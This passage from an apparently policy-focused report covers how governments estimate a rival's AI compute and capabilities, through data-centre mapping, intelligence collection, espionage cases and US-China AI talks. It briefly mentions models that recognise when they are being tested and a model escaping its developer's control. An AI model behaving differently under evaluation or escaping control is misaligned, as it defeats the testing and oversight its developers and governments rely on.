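Money is a cruder measure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a total that allows a rough guess at the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $12 billion would equip a little under half a gigawatt if Huawei's prices were similar. If Huawei charged more, the same revenue would mean fewer chips. Governments can also ask banks to report large purchases of AI hardware, though Wasil and colleagues warn that buyers may use shell companies.

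Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because smugglers avoid creating records. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because such estimates extrapolate from the cases that come to light. Analysts can also compare how much computing power China produces with how much it can access. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American advantage over China at 50 to 100 times in producing AI computing power but only about ten times in access to it. If both figures are right, Chinese companies get most of their computing power from sources other than domestic production. Those sources are smuggling, approved sales, chips that foreign factories may have made for Chinese front companies, and rented cloud computing, so the comparison gives only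 a high upper limit on smuggling.

Much of the remaining information comes from newspapers and official announcements. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half the data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and that Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have also built there. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek plans a site of about one gigawatt in the city, citing Bloomberg, whose sources were people familiar with the project. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. City officials who want investors have reason to advertise, so reports like these are more useful for finding sites than for measuring them.

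China also publishes a national total for computing power. It was 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). That would take roughly 790,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design that analysts still use as a unit of computing power. The total doesn't show how many of the machines were in use. Tao cites it alongside outside estimates of the American advantage, which range from fivefold to tenfold.

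### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose an analyst concludes that a site has 100 MW of IT power. Each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of server and network power, and can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers.

Chips = 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the analyst assumes 40 percent utilisation, meaning that training achieves 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds.

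Training compute = 71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Oracle's Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, as much computing capacity as 1,019,000 H100s. At that ratio, 100 MW would supply the equivalent of about 124,000 H100s, and a 90-day run would reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The range for power is Epoch AI's stated error, and the two kinds of hardware come from sites on its map. The ranges for utilisation and time are only illustrative.

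| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Result (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 71 to 140 MW | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Hardware | H100 | Chips at Zhangbei or Abilene | 0.6 or 3.8 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit, which doubles the speed | 4.4 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30 to 50% | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 60 to 180 days | 1.5 to 4.4 |

Using all the low values gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and using all the high ones gives 2.7 × 10²⁷, more than a hundred times as much. The type of chip accounts for the largest part of this spread. If the 100 MW has to power the cooling as well as the computers, Epoch AI's usual allowances reduce the number of H100s to between 51,000 and 60,000.

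### The public map and its gaps

Epoch AI's map is the most detailed public source on where AI computing power is located. It covered little more than a dozen sites when it appeared in November 2025. By December 2026 it covered 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent, because the world total is uncertain too.

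Most of the sites are American. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three were Chinese when the map had 86 sites, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. American local governments often put permits online, so an analyst can check a satellite estimate against a blueprint or a list of generators. Analysts usually have less to check their estimates against for Chinese sites.

The capacity estimates for the Chinese entries depend heavily on guesses about which chips they use. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost identical IT power, at 170 MW and 169 MW. Yet Epoch AI credits Horinger with the capacity of 81,000 H100s and Zhangbei with only 32,000, because it thinks that Huawei uses its own Ascend chips and that Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It inferred this from which chips were available and who was likely to own them. If Alibaba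 has installed the same chips as Huawei, the estimate for Zhangbei is too low by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but that range does not cover errors about the type of chip.

Ownership can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips at a large campus in Inner Mongolia, but marks both as speculative. Estimates can also go out of date quickly. The campus's IT power rose from 38 MW to 221 MW between July and December 2025.

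Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, which is the largest of any AI data centre in the world. The VNET campus has about 11 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Both figures support the view that China's big sites are much smaller than America's, but they compare only the sites that researchers have found, and the map's coverage of China is sparse.

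Small sites are harder to find than large ones because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and fewer people know about them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider large facilities mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but say that even some large ones could escape notice if deliberately concealed. Chip counts put an upper limit on what a hidden site could hold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is too many to rule out a large hidden site, though nothing suggests that the missing chips are all in one place.

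### Why a large site need not mean a strong model

The 100 MW site in the example could have trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in two days. An outsider who saw the site run for three months would not know whether its operator had trained one model with 46 times as much compute, run dozens of experiments, or only answered customers' questions. The Institute for Progress says that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public, but that is an average and does not show what a particular building is used for.

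Adding up a country's sites avoids part of this problem and also accounts for training runs spread over several data centres. If China had put every chip in its official 2025 total into a single 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation, the run would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A rival could reasonably have treated this as a ceiling for one run of that length using 16-bit numbers, provided the total was accurate and the developer used only computers in China.

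Chinese developers also use computers outside China. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 through cloud services on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Satellite images of China would not have shown that training run, and images of the Thai data centre might have shown that it was busy, but not who was renting it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* states that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but that the amount it rents is unknown. As far as its writer knows, cloud providers do not share that figure with the US government. It is also unclear who uses the large data centres in Malaysia on Epoch AI's map, since customers from several countries could be renting them.

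Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and capability. The Institute for Progress says that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the result of the example's 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run a year later with a tenth of the compute, using either a 10 MW site for the same length of time or the original site for nine days. Distillation can reduce the compute needed even more. An upper estimate of compute is therefore most useful for judging whether a rival could be training a model far larger than any that exists, but it is a weak guide to whether the rival can match a model that someone else built last year.

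### A proposal for American intelligence agencies

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress proposed that US intelligence agencies build their own system for monitoring AI computing power abroad. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with supply-chain records, intercepted communications and human sources to try to learn where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and what they use them for. The institute compared this to tracking nuclear material, which American agencies already do in support of international inspectors.

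Its main argument is that a government could not rely on a future agreement without some assurance that its rival has no large undeclared facility. The institute also thinks fast progress in AI may push governments into a deal before engineers have finished the equipment to verify it. In that case, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. They could start now, since they need neither a treaty nor the other side's consent. Past arms treaties have still made the job easier by forbidding interference with satellites.

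The agencies would add most where public researchers are weakest. Epoch AI largely follows leads from news reports and permits, while a government could search a whole country systematically and return to the same sites every few days. It could also try to find out who rents a building and which chips are inside, the two facts that satellite images leave most uncertain. The institute also wants the Commerce Department to keep a registry of AI chips, compiled from what American chipmakers know about their customers. The registry would narrow estimates of smuggling, especially if chips also transmitted their location, but it would not cover chips that Huawei makes.

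The public does not know how much of this the US government already does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists intelligence among the methods a state may be able to use alone, but calls its effectiveness unclear and notes that third parties would find the results hard to check. For example, if an estimate depended on an informant inside a data centre, the US government could act on it but might be unable to show an ally, or Beijing, how it knew.

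## Secret intelligence and how it is assessed

An engineer who works in a data centre knows what its chips are doing, which no satellite photograph can show. Much else that a government wants to know about a rival's AI exists only in documents, messages and people's heads, so intelligence services try to obtain it directly. They publish very little about how well they succeed, so outsiders have to judge from presidential orders, court cases, the agencies' unclassified reports and the record of earlier estimates.

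### What secret sources can add

Intelligence services persuade insiders to talk, intercept communications, and break into computer systems to copy files. Insiders can best explain what a piece of information means. A research lead at a Chinese company would know whether a training run had failed, how much better the staff expected the next model to be, and whether anyone had tested its safeguards. An intercepted call between a regulator and an executive might reveal what Beijing was about to demand of the company. Files copied from the company's servers could include test results for an unreleased model, or even its weights. A government that stole the weights, the company's most valuable product, could run the model and measure its abilities directly, as CAISI does with open-weight models.

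Secret collection gives unusually direct evidence about a rival's security. A service that breaks into a laboratory's network learns that outsiders can get in and that others may have done so already. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the network is secure, because another service may be more skilled.

Intentions are harder to establish. A stolen plan may never have had the leader's approval, and officials may be arguing about a question the leader has not yet considered. Even complete access to a company would not answer every question about its models. Anthropic's tests could not fully measure its Model 2, so a spy who read every result would have been as unsure as the company.

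Secret sources can also mislead. Informants may invent things for money or asylum, or pass on office gossip as fact. Eavesdroppers often miss the start of a conversation they intercept, and copied files soon go out of date.

### Who collects, and what they publish

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the government to assess foreign frontier AI projects. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists the Department of Energy, CAISI and the National Security Council as the bodies involved. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the call because DeepSeek had seemed to surprise many policymakers, although some public sources had pointed to the company's importance months before. Because those sources were available to anyone, more spying might have made little difference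 in that case.

President Trump gave the agencies a more direct order in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, to prioritise collection and analysis of foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The order covers everything from chips to finished applications, as well as AI governance and policy, so the agencies have to follow Chinese regulators as well as Chinese models. Trump also told the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The public text sets no budget and leaves sensitive matters to a classified annex.

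The agencies' main public judgement on Chinese AI is in their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, which calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and reports that China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The agencies point to China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, which it is using to spread AI at home and abroad. They do not estimate how good China's models are, how far they trail or how much computing power the country has. In the same document, they do give figures for missiles, expecting the number that threaten the American homeland to increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

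This judgement on China has hardly changed in a year. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the 2025 assessment also described a Chinese strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in a written statement (ODNI, 2026) that wide use of AI would carry risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", but she did not say how likely that was. The classified assessments may be much more precise. The House Homeland Security Committee had access to classified briefings when it questioned the American lead, but it did not have to rely on them because CAISI's public tests point the same way.

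American allies have published even less about particular countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months. Their warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is mostly advice to companies about software updates, access controls and old equipment. It does not mention any rival country or assess anyone's AI programme.

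Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. The Japanese company Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models, performs at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. An agency watching for the usual signs, such as large training runs in Japan, would have had no reason to expect it.

China publishes nothing comparable to the Annual Threat Assessment, so outsiders know little about what its intelligence services tell its leaders about American AI. The main civilian service, the Ministry of State Security, handles espionage abroad and counter-espionage at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. This gives the ministry a legal basis for asking a Chinese company what it has learned about an American competitor, but does not show that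 it has done so in any given case. Chinese authorities also worry about leaks to the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling there, partly for fear that the travellers would give away confidential information.

### Espionage against AI companies

Former American officials think AI companies are now among the main targets of foreign spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said there that China's Ministry of State Security would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had lagged well behind because the fight against terrorism had for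 years drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. The White House has told agencies to help protect AI companies, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it has for quantum computing.

Many of the public accusations concern distillation, including those in a White House memorandum described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Well-documented thefts from inside the companies are much rarer. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, and the company believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

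The fullest public record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who took thousands of pages of confidential material about its AI infrastructure, including hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train large language models. A jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's January 2026 announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government.

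Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August. He saw no evidence that the people Ding worked with in China had ties to the state (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions, which carried up to ten years each, stood (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI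 trade-secret theft*).

The case proves that one employee could carry off a large amount of material from a leading AI company, but not that any of it reached the Chinese state. A prosecutor has to prove a link to a government beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an intelligence agency would want to warn Google as soon as it thought the link was likely. The files were also of limited use for judging Google's progress. They described how the company builds and runs its computers, which would tell a reader a lot about its methods but little about what its next model would do.

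### Security at the cost of visibility

Trump's June memorandum offers willing AI companies information about threats and help with vetting staff, protecting data centres and testing their defences. The Institute for Progress wants the FBI, NSA and CIA to go further by helping companies monitor how employees use internal systems, divide up sensitive information so that each person sees less of it, and run operations to mislead industrial spies, including AI agents.

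Measures that stop spies from copying model weights also stop them from reading test results, safety reviews and plans. This is mostly a gain for Washington, but a Chinese government that loses its sources will still make estimates, with more guesswork. Anyone who plants false files cannot control how Beijing's analysts interpret them. The analysts may conclude that the American lead is much larger than it is, and Beijing may speed up its own programme in response.

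Companies can avoid some of this problem by publishing the less dangerous information. Although the Institute for Progress is interested in tighter security, it also asks companies to disclose more about their models' general capabilities and how far AI has automated their research. It argues that the leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would not change the balance between them. Specific breakthroughs would stay secret. This seems sensible, but a rival that distrusts American companies may discount what they publish and keep trying to steal the rest.

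### From fragments to an estimate

Suppose an American agency wants to know whether a Chinese company is secretly training a model far larger than any it has released. It has photographs of a busy data centre, an intercepted order for memory chips and a former employee's account. Its analysts ask how the former employee could know, whether his earlier reports were correct and who might want them to believe him. They also ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if there were no secret programme. The data centre would probably be busy either way, so the photographs add little. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US agencies, may then have to reconcile several such analyses.

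Bayes' rule determines how much a report should change a belief. Let S mean that a secret programme exists and R that a source reports one.

P(S given R) = P(R given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(R given S) × P(S) + P(R given no S) × P(no S)]

Say the analysts begin with a 10 percent probability that the programme exists, which is called the prior. Their source detects a real programme 80 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. If the source reports a programme, the probability becomes:

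0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 64%

Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a programme, and the source would report 80 of them. The other 900 would not, but the source would raise false alarms in 45. So 80 of its 125 reports would be correct. The source would report nothing in the remaining 875 cases, 20 of which would involve a programme, so when it reports nothing, the probability of a programme falls to about 2 percent.

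In the US agencies' standard vocabulary, 64 percent counts as "likely", which covers 55 to 80 percent. A second positive report of the same quality would raise the probability to 97 percent if it came from an independent source. If it came from the same person by another route, the probability should stay at 64 percent. It can be hard to tell these situations apart, because claims change as people repeat them. In August 2025, hackers used an AI tool in an extortion campaign. Gabbard's written statement attributed the campaign only to "cyber actors", while Defense One's account of the hearing called it "China-run". An analyst would have to find out where that label came from before treating the article as separate evidence against China.

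A rival can distort the calculation by hiding a real programme or planting signs of one that doesn't exist. The analysts may also start with the wrong prior. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability after a positive report | Probability after a negative report |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 64% | 2% |
| Good concealment cuts detection to 20% | 31% | 9% |
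| Planted signs raise false alarms to 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Prior of 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Prior of 90% | 99% | 65% |

Deception is dangerous because analysts who don't know about it will keep using the original figures. If the rival is hiding a programme well, they will put the chance that it exists at 2 percent after a negative report, when it should be 9 percent. If the rival is planting false signs, they will put the chance at 64 percent after a positive report, when it should be only 18 percent.

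A wrong prior can persist despite a good deal of sound evidence. An analyst who was 90 percent sure that the programme existed would still think it more likely than not after one negative report. A second, independent negative report should lower the estimate to 29 percent. The estimate will fall only if the analyst counts negative reports as evidence against the programme's existence, and an analyst who takes every failure to find it as a sign of clever concealment will never change their mind.

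Nobody can measure these rates for secret AI programmes, because there is no list of past programmes to check the sources against. The percentages that go into the formula are therefore judgements too. Writing them down at least lets colleagues see whether they disagree about the source or about the prior.

### Three estimates that went wrong

In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Fear of a "missile gap" became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election. By most later accounts, the Soviet Union had about four such missiles ready to launch in 1961. Analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet industry could produce and assumed that the Soviet Union would produce that many. But the first Soviet model was so cumbersome that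 the leadership chose to wait for better ones.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles itself, defended the highest estimates. Spy planes had covered only part of the country, so their failure to find many missiles didn't prove that there were few. Satellite photographs did much to end the dispute, and in September 1961 analysts lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. An analyst who assumes that China is putting all its chips into one enormous training run would repeat the mistake of 1958.

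American and British agencies made the opposite mistake about Soviet biological weapons, badly underestimating the size of the programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. Western agencies suspected a programme, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

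A weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine plant from above, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many Western experts thought such weapons had little military use and expected Soviet generals to agree. Soviet officials were also wrong about the Americans. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991.

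US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war because they started with too strong an assumption that Iraq had them. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

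The agencies had some reason for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than the agencies had believed. Because a lack of evidence had misled them before, analysts came to treat it as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. Saddam Hussein also remained ambiguous about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. When UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles, their reports did little to change opinions in Washington.

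The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories depended almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. American defence intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his account, but the analysts who relied on him never got to question him before the war. He later admitted he had made the story up.

### Proposals for better collection and analysis

The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology, with a single leadership, shared computer systems and staff in one place. It would concentrate on China's regulators, AI executives, research leads and chip companies, as well as laboratories' computer systems and the firms that service them. Its analysts would warn leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk, and report companies that were evading export controls or breaking safety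 commitments.

The institute also wants analysts in several agencies to see all the raw reporting from human sources and intercepts on Chinese technology. This addresses a weakness that became clear in the intelligence on Iraq. In 2004 the CIA's head of analysis told her staff that the agency's reports had sometimes described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought a second source had confirmed the first. Analysts who could read the original reports would be more likely to notice. But every additional reader could expose a source, by carelessness or on purpose, and a source inside a Chinese laboratory would be very hard to replace.

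Agencies also need people who can tell whether a technical claim makes sense. An analyst who doesn't know how developers train models can't judge a source's claim that a new method cuts the cost by 90%. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for AI specialists, and to start building a reserve of outside experts. Cara Labrador of IAPS had argued for a reserve of experts who already have security clearances, because the government can't wait months to hire and vet people in a crisis. The Institute for Progress also proposes hiring specialists from private companies under contract. They would know the technology well, but some would come from firms that compete with the Chinese developers they were assessing. Those specialists might have a stake in the conclusion, as the US Air Force did in the missile gap.

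A joint organisation may also make it easier for everyone to share the same wrong assumption. Before the Iraq war, the CIA argued that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts doubted this, and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both turned out to be right, but although the 2002 estimate included their objections, its main judgement did not change. For Chinese AI, the closest counterpart to the centrifuge experts is CAISI, which would sit outside the proposed organisation. CAISI could check the organisation's assessments independently if its staff are allowed to see the secret reports and somebody has to answer their objections.

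## Talks between governments

Governments can also learn where a rival's AI programme is heading by talking to its officials. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026 that Washington should keep talking to Chinese officials about AI for its own protection. She said talks were how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", how it is getting there, and what has worked and failed. A country that stays away, she added, gives up the chance to understand the other side's vulnerabilities and to exploit them. Chow (2026) reported her remarks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

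Talks probably reveal more about a country's direction than about its failures. Officials like to describe their plans and advertise their successes, but they prepare carefully to hide weaknesses. Chu's remark about exploiting weaknesses appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper, which gives Chinese negotiators another reason to be careful. Her argument also applies to the Chinese side, since every meeting lets its officials study the Americans.

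### What a delegation gives away

A government learns something as soon as it sees the other side's list of delegates. The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). The meeting achieved little on AI safety, but Washington learned which officials Beijing had put in charge of the subject and what they wanted. It learned much less about what Chinese AI scientists thought.

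A delegation's questions can reveal its worries. If it keeps asking how to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, it has probably seen this in its own country's models, though it may only be trying to find out what the other side knows. Refusals to answer are harder to interpret. If Chinese officials declined to say whether DeepSeek was training an unusually large model, they might be hiding one or protecting a company's plans, or they might not know.

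Answers are most useful when somebody can check them later. If a Chinese official had told American counterparts in advance that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, the Americans could have compared the promise with the release date and then tested the weights. They would have no similar way to check a statement that China has no stronger model in reserve.

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost the speaker nothing and that nobody can check. Such a statement carries little information if a liar would say the same thing. Suppose an American agency puts the chance of a secret Chinese training programme at 10 percent, and American diplomats ask about it. A government without a programme would always deny having one, and a government with a programme would deny it 95 percent of the time. After a denial, the probability is:

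0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5%

The denial has barely changed the agency's estimate. If the diplomats then ask to tour the suspected data centre, a government with nothing to hide might agree only half the time, because the site holds commercial secrets, while a guilty one might agree a tenth of the time. Agreement would lower the probability of guilt to about 2 percent, and refusal would raise it to about 17 percent. The request is informative because a guilty government has more to lose by agreeing than an innocent one. The agency would learn nothing about the programme from a gesture that either government could make just as easily, such as a state dinner, however expensive it was.

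Statements that are as easy to make falsely as truthfully can still be useful when both sides want the listener to know the truth. In a 1982 model, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that such messages can carry more information the closer the speaker's interests are to the listener's. If criminals stole the weights of a dangerous model, the government that found out first would usually want the other to believe its warning. Governments have no comparable reason to be honest about how good their own unreleased models are. The US government should therefore expect to learn more from talks about shared dangers than from talks about Chinese capabilities.

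### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva talks had no second round under President Biden. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, so either would find it awkward to disown. But neither can inspect the other's command system, and each gave up little by making the promise unless it had been planning to automate a launch. The United States mainly learned that China was willing to endorse the statement publicly.

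AI returned to the agenda after Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials in the United States and China in April 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said the two sides would start discussing it within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by the IAPS researchers Karson and Koh, quotes all three, but the speakers may not have meant the same thing. The two governments' accounts of the rest of the summit also differed. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that Washington promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

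The first session that either government announced came four months later, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. Her answer fits the other signs that economic officials now run these talks, though spokespeople often dodge such questions.

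The state visit produced the most specific texts so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the U.S. and Chinese versions. Both provide for a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

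Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement.

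| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement | "AI" |
| Next session of the dialogue (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (November) | Humans must take part in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

The last row matters most. Xi's sentence could refer to armies, but equally to chatbots or power grids, and Xinhua presents it as something he called for, not as a joint commitment. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out many uses of autonomous drones. In 2024 the two governments published the same narrow promise about nuclear weapons, but an American official who wanted to hold Beijing to the broader promise of 2026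 could point only to Bessent's television interview.

Small differences in translation can mislead. In Xinhua's English report, Xi warns of AI's "security risks", while the Xinhua text on the Chinese government's website has "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who hears "safety" may think only of a model that escapes its developer's control, when the speaker also means hackers, political unrest or foreign spies.

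It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither Xinhua's report on the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's later remarks mention a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. China's commerce ministry did give a date for the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

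Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known topic is tariffs, including a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has publicly put AI on the agenda, but in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include a date for the AI dialogue.

### The incident channel

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. He said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua said only that the officials had discussed issues relating to AI. Six days later, both governments announced the channel in one sentence each.

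Bessent's phrase overstates what an incident channel can do. The other government would learn from a warning that something had gone wrong, and perhaps how. It would learn nothing about models that behave well, and it would receive a warning only when the sender chose to give one. The channel also seems not to have been in use by mid-November. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) said Bessent hoped to build it with the Chinese side.

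The two governments have not published any rules for it. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody outside the two governments knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The detailed proposals Karson and Koh had made after the May summit give an idea of how much remains to be settled.

| Question | Published agreement | Karson and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
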